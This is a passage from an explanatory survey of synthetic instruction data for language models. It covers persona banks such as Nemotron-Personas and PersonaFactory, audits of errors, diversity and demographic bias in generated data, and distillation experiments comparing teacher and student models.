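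The banks use a probabilistic graphical model, which is a set of linked probability tables. A simple one might have the form

P(age, education, job) = P(age) × P(education | age) × P(job | age, education)

The software draws an age, then an education that fits the age, then a job that fits both. This makes a 19-year-old surgeon very unlikely, whereas drawing the three independently would produce some. A language model then writes a description based on the sampled facts. For its Singapore persona bank, NVIDIA (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

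Meyer and Corneil report in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that the whole family has about 53 million personas in seven countries. NVIDIA uses them in training its Nemotron models, for example as starting points for long training texts. The personas match real populations only to a limited extent, which NVIDIA attributes to the available data and the need to keep the statistical model reasonably simple. Census tables also contain little about what people want from an assistant. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which took its simulated users from the American personas, uses their attributes only as background and elicits preferences later, in simulated interactions.

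Other persona banks draw on different sources. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from the posts of real Bluesky users, after removing handles, links and contact details. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive, in a format with 1,290 fields. Some of its records come from statistical sampling and others from biographies, reviews and surveys.

A representative bank of personas will rarely contain unusual people. If 1% of users are hostile to the assistant, a proportional sample of 25 personas has a 78% chance of including none of them. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) therefore aimed for coverage, where a small group of personas spans the full range of attitudes, including rare ones. They wanted the personas for simulating people and stress-testing AI products, but a developer could also use them to generate questions.

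The persona generator is a program that calls a language model. It first places each persona on a few scales, such as budget and diet for users of a food-delivery app, and then turns the persona's position on those scales into a description. Each persona then answers a questionnaire in a simulation, and six measures score how widely the answers spread. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to improve code, rewrites the generator and keeps the versions that score best. The search ran for 500 rounds and took about three days.

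Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 of the resulting personas with 1,000 real people who had taken an online personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range of answers, while a sample from Nemotron-Personas covered 51.5%. Of the 100 personas, 98% fell within the human range. Their distribution was also closer to the human one, with a divergence of 0.99, compared with 3.00 for the Nemotron-Personas sample.

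The comparison is a little unfair to Nemotron-Personas, which NVIDIA built to match a national population rather than people who take personality tests online. Gemma 3 played every persona, so the scores also partly reflect how that model acts out a description. Paglieri and colleagues found that the model made the personas from the comparison methods polite and cooperative even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car.

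### PersonaFactory's two-layer profiles

All of these banks mainly describe who a person is. Doan and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the 200,000 published Persona Hub descriptions mention how the person writes. Questions written for a nurse and a surveyor may therefore cover different topics in the same careful, well-punctuated prose. With PersonaFactory, Doan and colleagues tried to fix this by restyling the user's side of existing conversations.

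Its profiles have two layers. The background layer covers age, gender, region, job, education, languages, hobbies, attitude to AI and skill with digital tools. The style layer covers sentence length, language mixing, typical errors, cultural references and a few personal quirks. It also has seven fields for typing habits: capitalisation, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message structure and sign-offs. Each profile ends with an example message.

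Three open models wrote the profiles from attributes that the researchers' software had sampled from a grid of 177 countries, 599 regions within them and 575 jobs. In early profiles, the most common Swiss jobs were watchmaker and software engineer, and people from Eastern Europe and Asia too often worked in agriculture. To avoid these occupational stereotypes, Doan and colleagues sampled jobs independently of region.

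This removes stereotypes but also true differences, so a fishing region gets no more fishermen than a mountain region. The bank is therefore a poor guide to any country's workforce, but this matters less for training data, where the aim is to keep the student from linking nationality with occupation. The released bank is also younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than a real population.

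A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, checked whether each profile was coherent, plausible and free of stereotypes. It kept about 95% of them. Removing near-duplicates left 743,010 profiles.

### One question through the pipeline

More than half of the conversations are from WildChat, a set of real chats with ChatGPT, and the rest are from two synthetic datasets. For example, a conversation might begin with "Can I freeze rice that I cooked 2 days ago?" and the user's next message might be "How long will it keep?"

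The software first detects the language of the question. In the standard mode, it looks for a persona who speaks that language, giving priority to one from a place the conversation suggests. The rice question suggests no place, so the software compares embeddings and picks the profile closest in meaning. It might find a 46-year-old school cook in Ohio who types in lowercase, drops full stops and writes "thx" for thanks. If no profile matches the language, the software leaves the original message unchanged.

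In a test on 400 conversations per method, matched personas led to visible style in 72.5% of rewritten messages, compared with 50.4% for random personas that shared the user's language. This is probably because a plausible persona gives the model more usable material.

The software leaves some messages unchanged, such as requests for code, a direct translation or an exact output format, because a small change in wording could spoil the task. In other messages, it masks numbers, code, web addresses and quoted text before passing the message to the model. The rice question becomes something like "Can I freeze rice that I cooked [A] days ago?"

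The model must then ask for exactly the same thing in the persona's voice, in the same language, without adding facts from the persona's life. It might write "can i freeze rice i cooked [A] days ago thx", and the software then replaces [A] with the original 2. If the model loses the placeholder, it has to try again. If the rewrite is less than half as long as the original, the software keeps the original.

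A second mode changes the language too. It picks a persona at random from the whole bank, translates the message literally and then restyles the translation. Doan and colleagues also tried translating and restyling in one pass, which produced slightly more style but preserved the request in 96.0% of messages, compared with 99.0% for the two-step version.

Next, the model regenerates the assistant's answer. The system prompt contains the cook's profile and instructions not to mention it or claim any personal experience. The profile should affect only the answer's formality, level of detail and choice of examples. For the cook, the answer might be "Yes, if it's been in the fridge since you cooked it. Freeze it today in a sealed container." Doan and colleagues later found that restyling only the user's messages made a student model worse at following instructions.

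The new answer also has to fit the rest of the conversation. If it had added "It keeps for a month," the user's next message, "How long will it keep?", would make no sense. A judge compares each answer with the next real message and can send it back for up to two revisions, and the simplest revision here is to delete the useful sentence. Under its instructions, the judge must also check that the answer contains the reason for the user's reply, and the possible reasons listed include factual errors and missing information. Taken literally, these instructions favour a flawed answer whenever the real user was reacting to a flaw.

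A final check screens for six faults: the wrong language, a broken format, text that is cut off, invented personal experience, incoherence or made-up content, and failure to address the request. Of the conversations that reached this check, 78.9% passed. Some faulty conversations still pass. In one published example, the assistant tells a story about a laboratory technician in Lyon and hints that it has inside knowledge.

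The finished record contains the restyled messages and the new answers, and the software discards the system prompt with the cook's profile. This is prompt distillation with a different persona for each conversation. A student can learn that people who type in lowercase and write "thx" get short answers, but it can't learn that school cooks in Ohio do, because nothing in the record mentions a school cook. The full release contains 1,237,976 conversations in 85 languages.

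### How much of the request and the style survived

Doan and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.5 judge whether about 597,000 rewritten user messages kept the user's intent and whether they adopted the persona's style. In results weighted to represent the whole release, 96.6% kept the intent, 67.1% adopted the style and 64.9% did both. Gemma-4-31B, the larger of the two rewriting models, did better than Ministral-3-14B on both measures.

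The 96.6% figure is generous because this check often overlooks added details. Doan and colleagues therefore had the same judge sort nearly every user message in the release into one of four categories:

| Strict label | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Same request | 74.0% |
| Added content | 18.5% |
| Dropped content | 4.1% |
| Changed scope | 3.5% |

About three in four messages keep the exact request. The looser check had passed 91.5% of the messages that the strict one flagged. Most of the flagged changes are small, and the judge labelled the core request intact in 97.2% of all messages. Two of the researchers labelled 100 messages without seeing the judge's labels, and both considered the core request intact in 92.

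Details added in a rewrite can still change what a good answer would be. One user asked for cheap things for tourists to do in Genk, a Belgian city. The rewrite, in the voice of someone from Vienna, ruled out museums, compared Genk with Vienna and asked for photos as proof of any café recommendation, all of which the rewriting prompt had forbidden. Similarly, adding "for the lunch line" to the school cook's question might make the right answer depend on the rules for school kitchens.

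The choice of rewriting model explains many of these additions. In a test on 800 messages, Ministral added content to 8.9% of them even with no persona in its prompt. Gemma added content to none without a persona and to 1.5% when given only the background layer. Doan and colleagues recommend training on the conversations in which every user message was labeled "same request".

The software also measured some habits without a judge. Rewrites followed the persona's emoji habits 92.2% of the time, its punctuation 69.9% and its capitalisation only 54.4%. Rewrites for personas who write long messages were 1.56 times as long as the originals at the median, but those for personas who write short messages were no shorter. The masking preserved 98.9% of numbers.

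### Separate fields or a written description

A developer could describe how the cook types in a sentence or two, or fill in the seven fields. Doan and colleagues compared the two methods on 518 real user messages, using the same persona and rewriting model. The judge gave a usable verdict on 433 pairs of rewrites. It found the rewrite based on the fields closer to the persona's style in 60% of these pairs, and the one based on the description closer in 33%. Both versions kept the user's intent 92% of the time. Three judges from outside the project also preferred the fields, in 54% to 71% of verdicts excluding ties, though the 54% could be due to chance.

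They also tested whole profile formats on 800 messages, including the format of SynthPAI, an earlier dataset of simulated Reddit discussions whose profiles contain a written description of the person's style.

| Profile format | Words | Style adopted | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Persona Hub | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

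The Persona Hub format hardly affects style because it contains almost nothing about style. The longer formats differ in both structure and amount of information, so the researchers also rewrote the full structured profile as free text of the same length. The structured version's advantage in style disappeared, with judges choosing it 50% to 51% of the time. But with Gemma as the rewriter, the structured version kept the exact request about 5 percentage points more often, and its messages read more naturally. Style seems to depend more on the amount of detail about typing habits than on structure, while the separate fields help the model keep the request unchanged.

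### Too casual to be typical

Adding more style to a message doesn't always make it more realistic. In a test on 182 English messages from WildChat, MiniMax-M2.5 judged which of two versions a real person had typed. It picked the PersonaFactory rewrite 67.6% of the time and the real message 17.6%, with the remaining pairs undecided. The rewrites began in lowercase and left out full stops about as often as real messages, but they had several times as many greetings, emoji and slang words. Casual typing evidently made the judge more likely to pick a version as the human one.

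People were harder to fool. In a small study with 11 completed forms in nine languages, AI experts thought humans had written 59% of the rewrites and 71% of the real messages.

Telling the model to use at most two such markers per message raised one judge's naturalness score from about 83% to 88%, but lowered style adoption from about 64% to 55%. Doan and colleagues recommend this limit, but they had already generated the released conversations without it.

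The benefit also depends on the starting text. Doan and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between the styles of two user messages. Rewriting raised it from 0.274 to 0.744 for model-written messages from NVIDIA's instruction data, but lowered it from 0.857 to 0.737 for messages from real users in WildChat. The real users already wrote in more varied styles than the personas did, so the main gain for WildChat was the added languages.

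For 234,723 of the conversations, the researchers also gave the assistant a persona, which was one of 12 answering styles they had written. Examples include compact prose that starts with the answer and a gentle tone for stressful topics. MiniMax-M2.5 chose a style to suit each user, and the answering model received it along with the user's profile. The answering model had to keep every fact the answer needed, and any explicit request from the user overrode the style. MiniMax-M2.5 chose a few of the styles much more often than the others, so a student model trained on these conversations would tend to use those few.

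## What inspection of the datasets shows about errors, sameness and bias

Inspecting a dataset means reading or measuring it without training a student on it, as Doan and colleagues did when they had a judge sort PersonaFactory's rewritten messages. Inspection takes few resources and shows what a student will practise on. It can't show what the student will learn, because a rare fault may do more harm than a common one.

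### Wrong answers

The best-known audit covers the data that GPT-3 wrote for Self-Instruct. Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, with one worked example for each, and one of the researchers judged them:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all the parts valid? | 54% |

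GPT-3 was evidently better at writing tasks than at completing them. With a sample of 200, the true share of examples without errors could plausibly be from 47% to 61%, and a second reader might have judged some examples differently.

Wang and colleagues argued that most of the faulty examples could still be useful for training because they had the right format or were partly correct. GPT-3's 33-point gain partly supports this. If much of the gain came from learning to answer and then stop, the model could have learned that about as well from wrong answers in the right format as from right ones, though wrong answers would be a bad way to teach it facts.

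Synthetic data from better teacher models still contains errors. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes an audit of 40 synthetic training answers, in which an LLM judge checked disputed claims against outside sources. The judge found a clearly false or invented claim in 11 answers (27.5%), or 16 (40%) when less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body, were included. The sample is small, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand, so the true rate could be well above or below these figures.

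Programming data can be cleaner. For *X-Coder* (2026), people examined 150 synthetic programming tasks from the fine-tuning data. They judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined and 87.3% of the chosen solutions correct. The expected test outputs were also correct for 87.3% of tasks. Of the wrong outputs, 94% arose because the task described a function without specifying how a program should read its input and print its result, and the test then expected an empty output. A simple rule could remove these cases, but no such rule exists for an invented accreditation body.

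These audits don't show a trend over time, because they covered different faults in different kinds of task. But the programming audit shows a weakness in filtering by tests. When a model also writes the tests, as GPT-4.1 did for Olmo 3's Python data, a faulty test can reject a correct program or pass an incorrect one.

### Three measures of variety

A dataset with no errors can still be repetitive. Chaudhary (2025), in *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data*, explains the usual ways to measure this. The simplest one counts n-grams, which are runs of n words:

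distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

Suppose a toy dataset has two instructions, "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon". It has 12 words, of which 7 are different, so distinct-1 is 7/12, or 0.58. It has 10 two-word sequences, of which 6 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.60. If we replace the second instruction with "Compose verses on the ocean", distinct-1 rises to 10/11, or 0.91, and distinct-2 rises to 1. By these measures the dataset now has almost no repetition, although its two tasks are practically the same.

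The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip store repeated strings only once, so a more repetitive dataset has a higher ratio. Chaudhary's example, which contains "Call an Uber" once and "Play the music" 100 times, has a ratio of 16.3.

Embedding distance is meant to compare meaning. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts, the distance is

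1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Averaging the distance over all pairs of texts gives a score for the dataset. Like Magpie's search for repeats, this method can catch rewordings, but the score depends on which texts the embedding model places close together.

Text length also affects distinct-1. A long text repeats common words such as "the", which lowers its score even when its ideas are varied, so fair comparisons need texts of similar length.

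### How much variety personas add

The main argument for Persona Hub was that a billion personas would produce varied data. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested this with several measures. They first compared prompts that models had written from personas with prompts from two human-written datasets, Dolly and No Robots. Their self-repetition score measures how often long word sequences recur across texts. Lower figures mean more variety in both columns:

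| Prompts | Writer | Compression ratio | Self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 2.58 | 2.95 |
| No Robots | People | 2.47 | 4.10 |
| Persona Hub | Model | 2.84 | 5.73 |
| Tülu 3 | Model | 3.20 | 6.96 |

The model-written prompts were less varied on all five measures. Task type may explain some of the gap for Tülu 3, since many of its prompts set exact format rules, which tend to use the same phrases.

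The researchers also tested whether personas make answers more varied. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and had models answer them without a persona, with a full description from Persona Hub, or with only the description's first clause (for example, a PR manager instead of a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers).

For DeepSeek-V3, the compression ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with the short version and 2.27 with the full one. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is much smaller, it was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either version. Telling Llama to keep its answers about as long as the human ones lowered the ratio to 2.57, over three times the effect of a persona. Personas did not improve either model's score for similarity in meaning. Kambhatla and colleagues concluded that personas increase variety in wording, mainly in larger models, but that extra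 detail adds little.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *PersonaHate*. To make training data for hate-speech detectors, they started with 457,000 personas, some from Persona Hub and the rest inferred from hateful posts on the message board 4chan. They selected 2,285 by repeatedly adding the persona farthest from those already chosen. Models then wrote a short monologue in which each character revealed their private views about a group of people, such as the followers of a religion.

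When GPT-4o-mini generated the text, using personas raised the average embedding distance between outputs from 0.42 to 0.58. The farther apart two personas were, the farther apart their outputs tended to be (Spearman correlation of 0.61).

Both findings can be right, because a Spearman correlation compares only rankings. Suppose three pairs of personas have distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their outputs have distances of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. The correlation is 1, even though the personas hardly change how varied the outputs are. The high correlation also fits the finding about extra detail, since a PR manager and a PR manager who knows about influencers are similar personas, and we should expect similar text from them.

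The tasks also differed. A monologue about a character's private views gets most of its content from the persona, whereas a creative-writing prompt already sets the subject. Kambhatla and colleagues found that answers from full and short personas were more alike when the prompt was longer. Because Zhang and colleagues chose personas that were unusually different from one another, their correlation is probably higher than it would be for a random sample.

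Developers can therefore get more variety by choosing very different personas, and tasks that depend on who is asking. Longer persona descriptions help less, unless they add detail about how the person writes, which was the kind of detail that changed users' messages in PersonaFactory.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several teachers may add less variety than expected, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real chats to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. For the 25 models examined in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, both from the same company, produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and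 wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies, yet both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and synthetic data from other models as possible causes. They couldn't test either, because most developers keep their training data private.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale rather than a proper baseline. To find a better one, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was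 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.75 may mean little more than that both models answered the question.

The reanalysis didn't explain all of the sameness. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. In new data from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared time to a river.

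People are fond of that metaphor too, so the models' answers should be compared with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites some evidence from creativity tests, where Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

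Using several teacher models still helps a little. Zhang and colleagues used eight, and removing any one led to a 3% to 8% change in a measure of how well the data covered the range of possible outputs.

### Sampling for more variety

Sampling at a higher temperature to make the data more varied changes the words but leaves the underlying ideas much the same, according to *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). A high temperature can also make text incoherent. Min-p sampling tries to prevent this by dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the model can choose only tokens with a probability of at least 0.06.

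Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, and 61% of the answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They suggested that developers also need to address sameness during training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

They tried changing the prompt instead, in one version telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled a measure of how many directions the answers' embeddings spread in, from 43.7 to 120.2. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a judge could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Here too, a persona changed the wording more clearly than it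 added ideas.

Another method, Verbalized Sampling, has the model list several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and then drawing one at random according to the listed probabilities. The method is meant to produce more than the most typical answer, which human raters tend to reward during training.

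The benefit of this method may come from asking for many answers at once rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with a plain request for many answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. In both cases, a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them.

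That advantage disappears when the developer starts a new request, because the earlier output is no longer in the model's context. *Dynamic Context Evolution* describes a system that stores ideas across requests, rejects near-duplicates and predictable ideas, and directs each new batch towards topics it has not covered. Self-Instruct's growing task pool and ROUGE-L filter were a crude version of this.

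### Who appears in model-written personas

Model-written profiles of people also show recurring patterns. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared over 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations with official labour statistics. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium wrote the profiles from a prompt that named only the occupation and the country.

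On average, the models underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. The models also tended to give almost everyone in an occupation the same gender, so a job held mostly by women could become almost entirely female in the data.

The figure for white workers somewhat overstates the problem because US statistics also count many Hispanic workers as white, while the models usually gave each person a single label.

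*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) prompted five models with answers to a personality questionnaire instead of an occupation. Each model turned 826 sets of answers into personas. GPT-4o made 99.0% of its personas white, 64.5% politically centrist, 34.6% progressive and 0.1% conservative. GPT-3.5 made 90.8% of its personas women.

The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that includes hostility and disregard for rules. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29.2% to 88.8% for GPT-4o but stayed below 1% for GPT-3.5. A dataset built from such personas could teach a student model to associate non-binary people with an unpleasant personality, even though no sentence in it states the link.

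White people were rare in the profiles based on occupations but made up nearly all of the personas based on questionnaires. The models were not identical, but the contrast suggests that the skew depends heavily on the prompt. A developer who corrects for the skew from one prompt could make the skew from another worse.

### Balanced attributes with unbalanced text

A developer can set the proportions in advance, as Doan and colleagues did for gender: 48.9% of their profiles are female and 49.1% male. This controls only part of the result. The chance that a dataset contains a given text is

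P(text) = Σ P(attributes) P(text | attributes)

Careful sampling corrects the share of personas with each set of attributes, P(attributes), but the model still determines what to write about each persona, P(text | attributes).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, show how much this second term can matter. For each US state, they drew the age, sex and race of 1,000 people from census data that preserve how these attributes occur together. Models then added detail in stages, first facts such as income and occupation, then opinions and tastes. For another set of personas, the models wrote free-form descriptions from the census attributes alone. Finally, a model answered questions as each persona.

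With Llama 3.1 70B in both roles, personas with only census attributes gave the most realistic simulation of the 2024 presidential election. As the model-written content increased, the results shifted left until the Democrats won every state. Personas with more model-written detail also preferred expensive green cars to cheap ones and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Their census attributes stayed the same, so the shift came from the details the models added.

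The descriptions were also unusually cheerful, full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", with little about hardship. Most models drifted left, but Yi-34B drifted right.

Gender shows a subtler imbalance, one that counting men and women would not detect. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) gave Olmo 3 equal numbers of male and female profiles, with the same 15 occupations and levels of education, and had it write a story about each person. They compared the base model with versions from three later stages of training. At all three stages, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's stories about men, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning, and at the next two stages it was too small to distinguish from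 chance.

### What census data can fix

Greco and colleagues argue that basing Nemotron-Personas on official statistics preserves "real-world structure". This should prevent a set of personas that is 99% white. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) tested how far the benefit extends by comparing a million Korean personas from the collection with official figures.

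Single attributes matched well. The sex ratio was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and provinces by about as little on average. Combinations of attributes were less accurate, as the share of women in different types of work shows:

| Type of work | Women, official figures | Women, personas |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Craft workers | 11.1% | 24.9% |
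| Clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Professionals | 48.3% | 49.0% |

A dataset can have the right totals but the wrong combinations. Suppose a town has 50 women and 50 men, and one of its 10 machine operators is a woman. If a program assigns sex and occupation independently, the town still has 50 women and 10 machine operators, but on average 5 of the operators are women. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each affect a Korean persona's occupation, with no interactions between them. Sex therefore has some effect on occupation in NVIDIA's personas, but much less than in Korea itself.

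Other combinations were worse. Korea has compulsory military service for men, and about 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty, compared with 1.1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25. Among the personas who were graduates in education, 40% had professional jobs, compared with 83% in a survey of real graduates, though that survey covered people early in their careers.

The American personas had a similar problem. About half of the construction labourers were women, 46.5 percentage points above the official share of 4%. The French personas matched the official shares of women in all six groups that Bae checked. Some of the gaps depend on how Bae matched job titles to official categories, but a second way of matching the Korean titles gave the same overall pattern.

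These errors make the personas unreliable for simulating a labour market, but they matter less for instruction data. A female machine operator is hardly a defect there, and Doan and colleagues broke the link between region and occupation on purpose. Bae points out, however, that it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a gap came from a deliberate effort to avoid stereotypes or from a model that was too simple.

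Census data also can't make a life story coherent. *Synthia*, which builds personas from real people's posts, compares its stories with others that a model invented freely. A judge found contradictions in 63% of the invented personas, 18% of those based on posts and 4% of those written by people. One persona, for example, had wealthy parents who needed help with their living expenses. Different models wrote the two synthetic sets, so the use of real posts may not explain the whole difference.

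### From the data to the model's behaviour

Gadhia and colleagues also tested whether inspection could have predicted a bias in a trained model. They had Olmo 3 write stories from profiles that didn't mention gender and recorded whether the person in each story was a man or a woman. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the person was a woman by 2.31. If the base model had written about women half the time, for instance, the fine-tuned model would have done so about 70% of the time. After two further stages of training, the odds were 3.14 times the base model's.

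The fine-tuning data are public, so the researchers could search them for a cause of the shift. Words that refer to women were only 7.7% more common than words that refer to men, a difference they judged too small to explain it. For most of the 15 occupations, the people mentioned in the data were mainly men, so anyone predicting the shift from those mentions would have expected it to go the other way.

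Some of the shift in this comparison may come from the prompts rather than the training. A base model can't follow instructions, so it received the opening of a first-person story to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write one. To separate such causes, researchers have to train models on different data and test them in the same way.

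## Controlled comparisons of teachers and what students gain from them

A controlled experiment changes one part of the training, such as the teacher or the amount of data, and keeps the rest the same. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues ran an early one in 2023, when Alpaca and similar student models seemed almost as good as ChatGPT (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, 2024).

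### High ratings and flat benchmarks

Gudibande and colleagues trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main source was ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

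The students did far worse on tests with fixed answers: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school maths). Training on more of ChatGPT's output barely changed the scores, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell. Using larger base models raised the scores steadily.

One published example helps explain the high ratings. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the difference. Gudibande and colleagues had already excluded coding questions from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

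Students did improve when the training data resembled the test. About 100,000 general ChatGPT outputs gave no benefit on Natural Questions, but 6,000 synthetic questions and answers of the same type as the test's raised accuracy greatly. Some of this difference may reflect answer format rather than knowledge. An answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so a student trained to write paragraphs like ChatGPT's could lose marks even when it gives the right fact. Training on answers in the expected format would correct this. The test prompts did include three worked examples, which should have limited the problem.

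### Does fine-tuning teach only format?

These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, a popular idea that a base model gets its knowledge and skills from its original training on raw text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to present them as an assistant would. GPT-3's large gain in Self-Instruct also fits, since it was trained on its own text with no stronger model involved. If the hypothesis is right, adding more of a teacher's answers should do little to improve a model's ability.

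ChatGPT's ordinary answers contain little of the work behind them. If the training answer to a maths problem is just "21", the student model is trained only to produce that number, whereas a worked explanation from the teacher trains it to produce every step. Reasoning models write long traces that also include checks, dead ends and corrections.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that was already an assistant, on 1.2 million such traces from QwQ-32B. They used supervised fine-tuning alone. The scores before and after are in percent:

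| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The researchers didn't use AIME 2025, the LiveCodeBench questions from this period or Humanity's Last Exam while designing the dataset, so they can't have tuned it to those tests. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many specialist fields, and both scores on it are probably close to chance.

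More data helped here, unlike in the ChatGPT experiment. Scores rose as the dataset grew from 316 examples to 31,600, and Guha and colleagues got good results from sampling up to 16 answers to each question. Removing answers that failed a check made no significant difference. This suggests that the traces teach students how to work through problems more than they teach particular answers, since a solution with a wrong result can still contain many sensible steps.

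A narrow version of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning changes only tone and layout, can't explain a 54-point gain in competition maths. It is harder to rule out a broader version, that fine-tuning draws out abilities the original training already made possible. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model from a base model without any teacher's traces, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct attempts. So a strong base model can reach this kind of reasoning without a teacher, though the essay describes the result as less efficient and slightly odd.

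Training data for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, raises the same question. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of a teacher model working on a computer. The trained model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. The gains were very uneven. Scores rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical-records benchmark but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test. The original model could presumably already write code, and some of the gain elsewhere may come from learning to operate the test software, which is closer to learning a format than to gaining knowledge.

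Raoof and colleagues also varied the number of examples and the number of tasks separately. When they generated more examples of the same tasks, scores stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. One of their four sources had only 997 different tasks, so they had a model produce over 21,000 versions by rewording these and adding constraints. With these versions, scores kept rising up to 100,000 examples, although the underlying problems were the same. Similar rewriting had made no reliable difference at 10,000 examples, so it may help only once a dataset is so large that more examples of the same tasks no longer improve scores.

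### Twenty teachers with the same instructions

None of these experiments settles which model to use as the teacher. Xu and colleagues compared teachers for ordinary instruction data by having 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions from Magpie. They trained five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers, then evaluated each student on AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests) and Arena-Hard (500 requests). In both benchmarks, a GPT model judges the student's answers against those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The main score is the average of the two win rates, with only the AlpacaEval 2 rate corrected for answer length.

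If stronger models made better teachers, the largest model in each family should have produced the best students. In five comparisons, a smaller model generally did better:

| Better teacher | Larger model from the same family |
|---|---|
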